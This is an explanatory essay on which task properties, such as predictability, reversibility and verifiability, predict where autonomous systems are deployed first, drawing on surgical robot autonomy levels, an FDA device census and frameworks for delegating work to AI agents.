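# Which task properties predict where autonomous systems are deployed safely first: evidence from clinical machines and AI agents

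## What autonomy, safe deployment and the three task properties mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, or part of one, without a person controlling each action. In medicine, robots already mill the cavity for a hip or knee implant while the surgeon watches, and others aim radiation at tumours following a plan that clinicians set beforehand. Yet no robot routinely stitches patients on its own, and lack of dexterity doesn't explain why. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, describes as its most advanced example a robot that joined the intestines of four pigs with more consistent stitches than expert surgeons achieved in the same setting.

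People may hand a task to a machine early when the surroundings are predictable, mistakes are easy to undo and someone can check the result. Other possible explanations are clinical need, cost and liability. If the task properties do matter, they might also help forecast which jobs people will next give to AI agents, meaning AI models with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Writers in this literature use "autonomous" and "safe" to mean different things, and nobody can test any of these ideas while they do.

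### Levels of autonomy

Self-driving cars already had an official scale of automation when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a six-level counterpart for medical robots. Most later writers start from their scale. At level 0 the robot only follows commands, as when a surgeon moves the instruments remotely from a console. At level 1 the surgeon keeps continuous control but the robot guides the hand, for example by blocking the tool at a boundary set in software. At level 2 the surgeon has discrete rather than continuous control, starting a task for the robot to do and stepping in if necessary. At level 3 the system works out strategies and a person picks or approves one. At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, rather like a surgeon in training. At level 5 the robot needs no human, which Yang and colleagues regarded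 as science fiction in 2017.

The example for level 2 was a running suture, which has not become routine for machines. A level therefore describes what a machine can do, possibly only in a laboratory, and not whether hospitals use it.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted the scale to classify the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. Their version, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), reserves level 0 for operations with no robot, so remote-controlled robots move up to level 1. This difference in numbering explains why Lee and colleagues put most systems at level 1, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts most commercial systems at level 0.

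LASR also breaks a task into four functions, and these are more useful than the levels. Someone or something has to generate a plan, select it from the alternatives, execute it, and monitor what happens. The split also appears in guidance from IEC (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment. Under LASR the work divides like this:

| LASR level | Generates the plan | Selects the plan | Executes | Monitors |
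|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, for a preprogrammed task | Robot |
| 3 | Robot proposes strategies | Surgeon chooses or revises | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot, no approval needed | Robot | Robot |

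"Monitors" here means the sensing the robot needs to continue the task. A surgeon may still stand by and supervise at any level.

A single number is a poor summary of a robot's autonomy. With the AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, the surgeon views the prostate through a scope and with ultrasound and completes a map of the tissue to remove. The robot then moves the jet autonomously, but it has no autonomy in choosing what to cut. Dental implant robots can do different amounts of the work and still count as level 2. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes a "semi-active" robot, which drills after the surgeon places its arm in the patient's mouth, and an "active" robot, which also finds its own way to the site.

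A robot's appearance also doesn't show whether it is autonomous. In July 2026, UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* described two humanoid robots removing a gallbladder in a preclinical trial, with people controlling them remotely throughout.

When graders give a bone-milling robot a single autonomy level, their answers range from 0 to 4. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, which mills bone following a plan that its software drafts and the surgeon approves, at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call the robotic milling of bone a level 4 action, because the machine, not the hand, removes the tissue. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a 2024 article, grades an earlier bone-milling robot, ROBODOC, at level 0 for its first use in patients in 1992 and at level 2 for knee replacements in 2000. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred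 the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, none of the robots it has cleared is autonomous. Much of this disagreement disappears when graders say which function the machine performs, and all of these writers could accept the description "the robot executes; the surgeon approves the plan".

### Automatic or autonomous

*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, instead distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine behaves completely predictably, adjusting slightly to outside conditions and failing if they vary too much. An autonomous machine copes with large changes by replanning its task, which requires wider knowledge of the field it works in. For example, a washing machine that adjusts the water to the load is automatic, while a housekeeper who finds the machine broken and takes the clothes to a launderette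 is acting autonomously.

By that standard, many of the machines now treating patients are closer to automatic than autonomous. Gumbs and colleagues describe the autonomy of bone milling, laser eye surgery and radiosurgery as programmed rather than learned. A comparison without these machines would include almost no deployed systems, so "autonomous system" has to cover both programmed and learned systems.

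The wide sense, however, includes automatic machines, which can succeed only where conditions vary little. If hospitals have mostly bought automatic machines, the finding that deployed machines work in predictable surroundings is partly true by construction. The best protection is to grade the task without considering which machine does it or whether any machine has succeeded.

### Predictability, reversibility, verifiability

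Lee and colleagues accept that autonomy levels, which describe machines, don't fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. The three properties describe tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics that matter when someone delegates a task, meaning they hand it over while a person or institution stays responsible for the result. The list includes uncertainty, reversibility and verifiability, but the paper defines each in only a sentence or two, too loosely for two people to grade the same task alike.

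Predictability is how well someone can know or model, before a task starts, what the surroundings will be like during it. Tomašev and colleagues include doubt about whether the task will succeed in "uncertainty". I leave that out because a task would otherwise count as predictable when machines do it well, which is the thing to be explained. A grader can ask whether a measurement taken before the start would still be good enough to work from at the end. If so, predictability is high. If the surroundings shift, but within known limits that a sensor can follow, it is medium. Otherwise it is low. A lift in its shaft is at the top of the scale and a taxi in city traffic is near the bottom. A ferry on a tidal river falls in between, because the currents follow a known schedule but the wind doesn't.

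People can also make a task more predictable by preparing for it. In laser eye surgery, for example, the surgeon docks the eye to the machine before the laser fires, which holds the eye still. Graders should therefore assess the task after its usual preparation and note what that preparation was, so that they all grade the same version of the task.

Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo an error after noticing it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example that drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not. Reversibility is high if someone can restore the earlier state with less effort than the task itself took, medium if a repair is possible but takes more effort than that or leaves some lasting effect, and low if nothing can restore the earlier state.

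Reversibility is easily confused with two related ideas. One is the size of the stakes, which Tomašev and colleagues list separately as "criticality"; shredding an old shopping list is irreversible but harmless. The other is the ease of handing the job back to a person. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) names nine factors to weigh in choosing a first orthopaedic operation to automate, including how much harm the patient suffers if the team has to convert to a non-autonomous procedure. That matters a good deal, but a surgeon who takes over from a robot prevents the next error without undoing the last one.

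Reversibility also seems at first to be a bad predictor. A surgeon can often take out a poor stitch and place another, but nobody can put back bone that a robot has milled away or withdraw a dose of radiation. Judging by reversibility alone, one would have expected sewing robots to arrive first.

Verifiability is how reliably and easily someone can tell whether a task was, or will be, done correctly. Anyone can check a newly cut key by turning it in the lock, but a family may not know for decades whether it chose the right school for a child. Verifiability is high if someone who did not do the work can check the result by a test or measurement, with a small fraction of the effort the task takes. It is medium if the check takes expert judgement or a large part of the original effort, and low if no one can tell until the eventual outcome is known. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs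 at the high end of the range and open-ended research at the low end.

### Checking before and checking after

That definition covers both "was" and "will be", and the difference between them may be what rescues the bone-milling case.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a step after the work is done. A worker gives a job to an AI system, decides how closely to check the output, and corrects the errors they find. The expected cost of those corrections is $(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w$, where $p_a$ is the chance that the AI gets the job right, $\phi(s)$ is the chance that a check of intensity $s$ catches an error, and $C_w$ is what it costs the worker to do the job by hand. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the check catches 80% of errors, corrections cost on average 8% as much as doing the job by hand. If a faulty result needs only a quarter of the work redone,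 the figure drops to 2%.

This arithmetic assumes that the work can be redone, as a report or a piece of code can. A surgeon can't redo a hole in a thigh bone, and even a perfect inspection afterwards would provide little beyond an accurate account of the damage. How far a task can be reversed therefore limits the value of checking it afterwards.

A check before commitment is not subject to that cap. It is a test of the plan or the machine that someone makes before any action that cannot be undone. For example, a printer sends the author a proof before the print run, or a person reads an AI agent's draft email before it goes out. In surgery, Lee and colleagues observe that the existing level 2 and level 3 robots limit risk in this way, by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot will do. In bone milling, the surgeon validates the plan and then registers the anatomy, lining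 up the plan with the patient's actual bone, before the robot removes anything.

Even a correct, approved plan can be carried out wrongly if the registration is wrong or the tool drifts. A full check before commitment therefore has to cover the machine and the registration as well as the plan. Real procedures vary in how fully they cover all three.

Checking can also happen during the task, and Tomašev and colleagues divide this into continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. A surgeon with a finger on the stop button is monitoring continuously, which limits damage but does not repair it. Because the timing of a check matters, a task needs two grades for verifiability, one for what someone can check before the irreversible step and one for what they can check after it. A task can easily score high on one and low on the other.

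### Deployed, stalled and safe

A system is deployed when an authority has authorised it, people have used it in routine practice outside trials, and they still use it. Systems often meet some of these conditions but not others, so each condition needs its own entry.

Machines are often authorised but little used. Yang, Kang and colleagues describe several robotic catheters, thin tubes that a robot steers through blood vessels, which companies have introduced into clinics over the past two decades. Few hospitals took them up, because most were remote-controlled versions of ordinary catheters that added expense and time without clear benefit to patients. An authorised machine can also go out of use. The FDA cleared its first surgical robot, the endoscope holder AESOP, in 1993, but Attanasio and colleagues list both it and its relative ZEUS as discontinued.

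A system has stalled when it has worked in experiments or been authorised but is still not in routine use years later. There is no natural cut-off for the number of years, so any claim that a system has stalled should include the date of its first success.

Claims about surgical autonomy can mislead when they mix experiments with deployment. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robotic systems have removed gallbladders autonomously and that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4". The 2025 abstract that MedicalBrief reprints reports eight successes in eight attempts, all on organs outside a living body, but a reader could easily assume that the operations were on patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human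 patients, and Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot above level 3.

"Safe" is the hardest of the three words to justify. A system has a good safety record when someone has counted the harms, knows how many times people used the system in ordinary practice, and can compare the resulting rate with the rate for the same task done by hand. Authorisation doesn't establish safety. Most of the robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed reached the market after their makers showed, through non-clinical testing, "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, and only 39% came with any data from patients. Wide use doesn't establish safety either if nobody counts the injuries.

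A record with no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the number of uses is known. A robot that failed three times in every ten would still succeed on eight gallbladders in a row about once in seventeen tries, so the earlier result of eight successes cannot rule out a failure rate that no hospital would tolerate.

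## What theory predicts about which tasks are delegated

Most people who have written about delegating work to machines wanted to help designers decide what to automate. Few tried to explain why hospitals bought some robots while others never left the laboratory. Using their advice to predict which tasks are delegated means assuming that surgeons, hospitals and regulators mostly do what is sensible for everyone involved. That is a strong assumption, because the surgeon who chooses a robot rarely pays for it and does not face the patient's risks.

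### Frameworks from engineering

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split an operator's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The paper recommends judging a design first by its effects on the people who remain in charge, who may lose track of the situation, grow complacent or forget their skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Where a wrong decision would have serious consequences, it advises leaving the choice with a person.

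Bone milling fits this advice fairly well, since the surgeon approves the plan and the robot cuts. But a robot that placed stitches where a surgeon had marked them would fit it too, and no such robot is in routine use. The scheme is better at predicting how people will divide a job with a machine than which jobs they will share with one.

Safety in robotic surgery depends heavily on the surgeon being able to step in. *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2020) points out that a surgeon who has lost track of what the robot is doing may be unable to take over when it malfunctions. A stop button is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, especially on a robot that does most of the work itself.

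Engineers of unmanned vehicles gave more weight to the surroundings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) describes each machine by how complex its mission is, how complex its environment is, and how little human help it needs. A machine that needs no help but does only a simple job in simple surroundings doesn't count as highly autonomous.

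An appendix to the framework scores each axis from 0 to 3 and adds the scores. A total of 5 can mean a machine that works almost alone (3) on a simple mission in simple surroundings (1 and 1), or one that needs a lot of help (1) with a harder mission in harder surroundings (2 and 2). The group offered the equal weighting only as a hypothesis. If it is roughly right, then at any given level of technology machines will work alone in simple places first.

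The ALFUS group also separated environmental changes that the machine causes from those it doesn't. This distinction is useful for surgery. Milling changes a bone only by removing what the plan marked for removal, but a needle drags on the surrounding tissue, so the next stitch goes into tissue that has moved.

Panesar and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Surgical Robotics*, applied the three axes to surgery, contrasting the bones of a limb with a cavity full of soft organs. In their account, the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, automates part of a joint replacement. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental stitching robot, worked with almost no human help, but only in a tightly controlled experiment. Its high score for independence came partly from this simplified environment.

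Nagy and Haidegger explain that soft tissue is much harder for robots than rigid tissue. A robot can line up its instrument exactly with rigid tissue, but soft organs keep moving and deforming, so no tool path computed in advance stays valid. ALFUS captures this difference but has no axis for whether someone can undo a mistake or check the work.

### An illustrative rule

A simple rule can bring the missing properties in. It is an illustration, and none of these writers proposed it in this form.

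Suppose that a machine has a chance $p$ of making an error, and that the error would do harm $H$. A check catches the error before it does harm with probability $d$, so harm occurs with probability $p(1-d)$. Someone can then undo a share $r$ of the harm, which leaves $(1-r)H$. The check costs $c$. If $B$ is the gain over having a person do the task, delegation is worthwhile when

$$B > c + p(1-d)(1-r)H.$$

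$B$ has to include the harm that the person's own errors would have caused, or the comparison is unfair to the machine. Take $H$ = 100,000 dollars and $p$ = 0.02. The expected loss, leaving aside the cost of checking, is then:

| Chance that a check catches the error first ($d$) | Share of harm that someone can undo ($r$) | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20 |
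| 0 | 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 |

Early checking and reversibility can substitute for each other. An irreversible task may still be a good one to delegate if a check beforehand catches nearly every error, so surgeons might delegate bone milling to robots before bowel stitching.

The two cases have the same average loss but differ in how often losses occur and how large they are. If a check catches 99% of errors and the rest can't be undone, one task in 5,000 ends in the full loss of 100,000. If there is no check but repair recovers 99% of the loss, one task in 50 ends in a loss of 1,000. Someone who cares only about averages would be indifferent, but a patient or a regulator probably wouldn't be.

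Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the error in time, so checking the work afterwards is part of what makes a task reversible in practice. For example, a surgeon joining two ends of bowel can redo a stitch that looks wrong while the patient is still open, but a leak may only become apparent days later, when the patient is already ill. If repairs could undo 99% of the harm but people notice only half of the errors while repair is still possible, then $r$ is about 0.5 and the expected loss is 1,010 instead of 20.

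Early checking has a similar weakness, because a test of the plan can only find errors that exist at the time. If half of the errors arise later because the surroundings change, a check that catches 99% of the existing ones has a $d$ of about 0.5, and the expected loss is again 1,010. Predictability matters in the rule because it lowers $p$ and determines how long an early check stays valid. On this account, a robot needs a predictable environment most when its actions are irreversible.

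The 0.99 figure is also hard to establish. If the true value is 0.95, the loss is 100, five times as large. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses at most 1% of errors, a tester would have to plant about 300 errors and see the check catch them all. Early checking can in principle substitute for reversibility, but few people will know exactly how well it does.

### Delegation to AI

Tomašev and colleagues include all three properties in their list of task characteristics and use them to advise on how to delegate work. One of their proposals, "contract-first decomposition", is to delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome, and otherwise to split it into smaller pieces until each can be checked. On this view, people will delegate parts of a job long before the whole. Nagy and Haidegger recommend something similar for surgery, dividing an operation into small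 standard motions that a robot can do one at a time.

Tomašev and colleagues also think that stable environments suit fixed checkpoints, while uncertain ones need people to step in as problems arise. This fits the rule's link between predictability and early checks. They add that some tasks are too small to justify the overhead of negotiating and verifying. If $H$ were 100 dollars instead of 100,000, the expected loss with no safeguards would be 2 dollars, so a 5-dollar check would cost more than it could save. People may therefore let machines do trivial jobs unchecked even when checking is possible.

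*Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker and an institution whose interests can differ. The worker chooses between doing a job by hand, giving it to an AI and checking the result, and giving it to an AI without checking. The institution cares about the result but can't directly control the choice. The worker's gain is proportional to the share of the work delegated, so the best share is all or nothing, except in a tie. A small change in how well a worker spots errors can make them switch abruptly between options.

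In the paper's illustrative example, unchecked delegation can benefit the worker but harm the institution. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success adds 8 for the worker and 14 for the institution, and failure subtracts 6 and 12. Working by hand also subtracts 2.5 for the worker's effort, of which the institution counts 30%. By hand, the worker nets 2.0 and the institution 6.75. A worker who is very bad at spotting errors does better by delegating everything unchecked, for a net 3.1, but the institution's net falls to 4.9. If the worker is instead good at spotting errors (a reliability of 1 in the paper's notation), checking is worthwhile, and the institution's net rises to about 8.5.

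People may therefore delegate a task widely because it saves them effort, even though the result is worse for those who depend on it. Heavy use alone does not show that a task is safe to delegate.

Zhu and Cai (2026) set a stricter standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. Under what they call justified delegation, an institution should widen an AI agent's scope only if evidence shows that it can detect failures, recover safely, keep the agent's authority within bounds, trace what happened and keep people in effective control. They present this as a heuristic, not a law about what institutions do. Requiring both detection and recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that one can replace the other. Bone milling could meet the recovery requirement if recovery means stopping safely and finishing by hand, which is the more reasonable reading, but not if it means restoring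 the original state.

All these accounts take the machine's error rate as given. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes an explanation for it. Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. By contrast, anyone can invent a diet, but testing whether it benefits people in general takes years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

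Wei lists five conditions under which a model gets a lot of clear feedback in training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by quality. People can also make a task easier to check beforehand, for example by writing tests for a program or preparing an answer key.

Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. But as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so there are few failures on them to compare with these successes. Wei's law is plausible, but this record alone doesn't establish it.

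Verifiability in training affects what AI can learn, which is different from what people will accept unchecked. A developer can train a stitching robot on laboratory tissue and pull the stitches apart to measure their strength, but a surgeon can't test a patient's stitches that way. Verifiability in training lowers $p$, while verifiability in use raises $d$ or $r$, and a task can easily have one without the other.

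### Necessity, cost and liability

Perhaps the properties of the task matter less than how badly people need the machine. Dupont, Nelson, Goldfarb and colleagues (2021) observed in *A decade retrospective of medical robotics research from 2010 to 2020* that medical robots in current use typically have only the autonomy "needed to be clinically useful". A powered lower-leg prosthesis would be useless if the wearer had to steer the ankle at every step, so it moves by itself. Surgeons do well when they control keyhole-surgery robots continuously, so those robots offer only limited assistance.

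According to the necessity hypothesis, hospitals adopt autonomy where people can't do the task well by hand, and only as far as they need it. In the rule above, $B$ is small if surgeons already do a job well, so even a perfect check won't make delegation worthwhile.

The hypothesis is hard to test without a definition of "needed". Surgeons fitted hip implants by hand before there were milling robots, so a robot was not strictly necessary. But the fit depended on the surgeon's skill, and robots made it more accurate and consistent, as Pierre Dupont, who led the 2021 review, says in Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now* (2025). If any improvement counts as a need, every successful robot was necessary and the hypothesis explains nothing. The strict version, in which a robot is needed only when people can't do the task well by hand, is the one worth testing.

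In the same interview, Dupont goes beyond need and attributes the autonomy of milling robots to their problem being well defined and easy to model. He considers soft-tissue surgery harder because surgeons rely on a sense of how hard they can squeeze tissue and how it will deform when they pull or cut it. He places catheter procedures in between, because their geometry is less well defined than in orthopaedics but much simpler than in soft-tissue surgery.

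He puts the smallest realistic market for any medical device at about $100 million in sales a year, and says venture investors want at least $1 billion. Because robots cost so much to develop, he says a medical robot should have a market of several billion. Keyhole surgery and orthopaedics both have markets that large, partly because one robot can do many procedures. Hospitals ask whether patients will have fewer complications and go home sooner.

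Yang, Kang and colleagues expect autonomy to pay for itself through shorter operations, fewer disposable instruments, less radiation and quicker training. Autonomy has no financial return apart from such gains, so a hospital whose surgeons stitch well has little reason to pay extra for a machine that stitches equally well and no faster.

Cost doesn't always count against autonomy, though. Dupont and colleagues argued in 2021 that it would be much easier to add autonomous functions, such as automated suturing, to robots that hospitals already find worth having than to sell a new robot on its autonomy. Their review also gives a reason why nobody has needed autonomous suturing, but adding it to existing robots might be cheap.

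Liability is the remaining rival explanation. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the levels of autonomy in 2017, treated regulation, ethics and law as barriers that rise with the level. A paper quoted in The Register's *Robo-surgeons, self-driving cars face similar legal, ethical headaches* (2017) lists the surgeon, the hospital, the robot's designer and the insurer as potentially responsible for an error. According to Nagy and Haidegger, courts up to 2020 had always placed full liability for keyhole robotic surgery on the surgeon. They add that the FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and that a robot making its own medical decisions would be closer to practicing medicine.

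If the surgeon is liable for errors, the surgeon has good reason to insist on approving the plan beforehand. The manufacturer also has reason to sell machines that only carry out approved plans, because a machine that did more might shift liability to the manufacturer. Liability could therefore produce the same pattern as early checking, in which machines execute and people approve. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, since a surgeon's approval of a plan both catches errors and settles who is responsible.

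### Predictions for milling, radiosurgery and suturing

The accounts lead to these expectations about when hospitals will hand each task over. "Reversibility alone" is included for comparison.

| Account | Bone milling | Radiosurgery | Soft-tissue suturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFUS, by environment | Early | Early for still tumours, later for moving ones | Late |
| Reversibility alone | Late | Late | Early |
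| The illustrative rule | Early, if checks cover the plan and its alignment with the bone | Early, if checks cover the plan and the machine | Late |
| Verifier's law | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Machines learn to do it well, but use may lag |
| Necessity, strict version | Guidance for the surgeon's hand, with little further autonomy | Early | Late |
| Cost and payment | Early, because the market is large | Early, if one machine can treat many kinds of tumour | Late as a new robot, sooner as an added function |
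| Liability | Early, with a surgeon approving the plan | Early, with clinicians approving the plan | Late if the robot must change its plan as it works |

The verifier's law has little to say about milling and radiosurgery because those machines follow programmed paths and didn't learn the task from feedback.

Radiosurgery is a poor test of these theories because nearly all of them predict that it would be delegated early. Nobody could aim radiation by hand from many angles with the accuracy required, so the task needs a machine. The conditions are also predictable, at least for a tumour in the skull, which barely moves relative to the bone around it. A tumour in the lung moves with each breath, so if predictability matters, radiosurgery should have reached the brain before the lung, and treating the lung should have required some way of tracking the motion.

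Suturing doesn't do much to distinguish between the accounts either. Surgeons can do it well, the tissue moves, leaks can show up late, and blame is harder to assign when a robot replans as it goes. If suturing robots have stalled, every account except reversibility alone predicts this or at least allows for it.

Milling is more informative because two kinds of robot can do it. An active robot moves the cutter itself while the surgeon watches. A haptic robot leaves the surgeon to move the cutter but blocks it at a planned boundary. Both start from a plan, work on the same bone and remove material permanently. If the necessity theory is right and the haptic robot is accurate enough, hospitals should prefer it, because the extra autonomy adds nothing that patients need. The three task properties don't favour either design, since the task is the same. They can explain why autonomy can work in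 milling, but if hospitals mostly choose haptic robots, something else has to explain how much autonomy they want.

Removing a clot from a brain artery after a stroke, when no specialist is nearby, could be a better test of the two accounts because the task is urgent and the surroundings are difficult. Dupont and colleagues expected large increases in autonomy there because it would bring treatment to more patients and sooner. But a mistake could cause a bleed that no one can reverse, and each patient's vessels are different. The necessity account therefore predicts that autonomous clot removal will be deployed early, while the task-property account predicts that it will come well after milling.

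## What regulators have authorised: a census of surgical robots

US hospitals can hand a task to a surgical robot only after the FDA has allowed a company to sell one, so the FDA's records are a good place to start checking these predictions. Lee and colleagues went through the records up to December 2023 and graded every surgical robot they found. Their list rules out the simple idea that machines can take over work on bone but not on soft tissue.

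### The 2024 census

Lee and colleagues downloaded every decision since January 2015 from two FDA databases. One covers the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other covers the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the risk of a device that has no such predecessor. Later devices can then use that device as their point of comparison. The team also ran a keyword search on a third database, which catalogues devices by identification number. One researcher screened all 37,981 records, and 49 distinct robots remained at the end.

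| LASR level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the surgeon stays in control and the robot assists | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2: the robot carries out a preprogrammed task | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3: the robot proposes a plan and executes it once the surgeon agrees | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Six of the seven robots above level 1 came with clinical data, compared with fewer than a third of the others. Seven is a small number, but most of the less autonomous robots reached the market on bench tests alone, and most of the more autonomous ones did not.

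Autonomy has grown slowly, and mainly at level 2. Fifteen of the 49 robots were first cleared before 2015, and their makers later sought clearance for extra features. The other 34 were new. The FDA first cleared two of the three level 3 robots in 2011 (one for harvesting hair, one for prostate biopsy) and the third, the bone-milling TSolution One, in 2015. It cleared no new level 3 robot in the next eight years. Three of the four level 2 robots date from 2017 or later.

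The level 2 robots do very different things. AquaBeam cuts tissue by itself. The TMINI is a handheld bone-cutting tool that corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand. With the CorPath GRX, a doctor steers catheters from a joystick and can call on a set of automatic movements. The Senhance is a keyhole-surgery robot that can move its own camera while the surgeon does the operating. When the FDA cleared the Senhance, it presented the robot as an example of technology that lets a surgeon control and move instruments. That description and the level 2 label are both fair, but a reader who saw only the label might think the Senhance operates on people's abdomens by itself.

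Only two of the seven robots above level 1, the TSolution One and the TMINI, work on bone, but this may be because there are more soft-tissue robots. About a third of the new robots since 2015, roughly 11 of 34, were for the spine, knee or hip. Two of those 11 (18%) were above level 1, as were two of the other 23 (9%). Two more soft-tissue robots above level 1 would have closed that gap, and the three older machines above level 1 all work on soft tissue. The census is therefore at most weak evidence that bone is easier to automate.

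Very little of this autonomy comes from machine learning. Lee and colleagues found that most of it is closed-loop control, in which a machine measures something and adjusts its movement by fixed rules. Manufacturers mentioned machine learning in their FDA submissions for two of the 49 robots, and claimed it only in marketing for three more.

### What the FDA has authorised since

By December 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Much of the newer autonomy concerns the camera. In the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) gave the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose software recognises the surgeon's instruments in the picture and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. Covidien's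 Touch Surgery Aide does less, marking on the screen where an instrument left the view. The Robot Report has also covered a first operation with an AI-guided autonomous camera on the MARS, a robot already in the census.

Cameras are a useful test of the three task properties. The inside of an abdomen during an operation is about as unpredictable as surgical settings get, and no one can approve the camera's path in advance because it depends on what the surgeon does next. But the surgeon sees a bad camera movement at once and can reverse it in a second or two, so reversibility and immediate checking seem to be enough here without predictability. The stakes are also low, though, which might explain the result equally well.

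Other recent authorisations are less informative about autonomy. The Robot Report noted clearance of Mendaera's Focalist, a handheld robot first launched at selected institutions. Craven (2026), in *Recon*, listed an August 2026 FDA decision on AI features for Johnson & Johnson's Monarch, a robot that reaches into the lungs through the airways. "AI features" could mean anything from clearer images to automatic steering, so readers cannot infer the level of autonomy from the decision without knowing which function the software performs.

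### The research pipeline

Highly autonomous surgical robots also appear to be rare in research, which suggests that a regulatory bottleneck does not explain their shortage in the census. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 129 studies, published between 2010 and May 2022, of AI meant for use during robotic operations. It classified 97 of them (75%) as level 1, 30 (23%) as level 2 and 2 (2%) as level 3.

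The pipeline therefore has a larger share of level 2 work than the market and, if anything, a smaller share at level 3. These percentages are not quite comparable with the census, because Vasey and colleagues used the original 2017 scale, which places remote-controlled robots one level lower than LASR does. They also counted studies, many of them about a single component such as instrument-tracking software, whereas Lee and colleagues counted whole machines.

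No study involved a human patient, although the team searched trial registries as well as journals. Of the studies, 116 (90%) used simulation or artificial materials, nine used animal or other organic tissue outside a living body, and four used live pigs. One of the two level 3 systems steered a flexible needle to several targets in a synthetic liver through a single insertion point. The other planned a path for a flexible probe into the brain and helped guide it.

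Vasey and colleagues reviewed only software that had learned from data, and left out radiosurgery and robots that only insert straight needles. These criteria exclude most of the autonomous machines that doctors can already buy, such as a bone mill that follows a programmed path. The other review covers mostly programmed machines with one narrow job, so the two reviews describe largely separate populations. Most of the learned software is for general skills such as suturing or instrument tracking. Over half of the studies of it appeared in the last three and a half years of the search, so it is too early to conclude that this work has stalled.

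The review illustrates why the accuracy an AI needs depends on its level of autonomy. An AI that picks the right tissue to remove 90% of the time might be acceptable if a surgeon checks every plan before it is carried out, but not if a person only supervises occasionally. If the surgeon catches nine out of ten wrong choices, for example, the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

### Three machines that work on soft tissue

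AquaBeam, ARTAS and the Mona Lisa biopsy robot are the hardest cases for the rule that soft tissue resists automation.

An enlarged prostate squeezes the urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the bladder. Surgeons have traditionally relieved the pressure by cutting tissue away from inside with a heated wire. AquaBeam, made by Procept BioRobotics, cuts with a jet of water instead. The surgeon passes the instrument up the urethra, places an ultrasound probe in the rectum, and clamps both in position. On the live ultrasound picture, the surgeon marks how far the jet should cut at each point along the gland, leaving a margin around structures such as the muscle that keeps urine in. The surgeon can revise this map until cutting starts. The robot then moves the jet along the gland, following the map, while the surgeon watches and can stop it. Because the jet produces no heat, it doesn't seal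 the blood vessels it opens, and the surgeon has to control the bleeding afterwards.

Registration errors are less of a risk with AquaBeam than with bone milling because the surgeon draws the cutting map on an image of the prostate as it lies, with the instrument already in place. The water jet also doesn't grip or pull the tissue as a needle does. Although the prostate is soft, it behaves somewhat like a rigid object during the few minutes of cutting.

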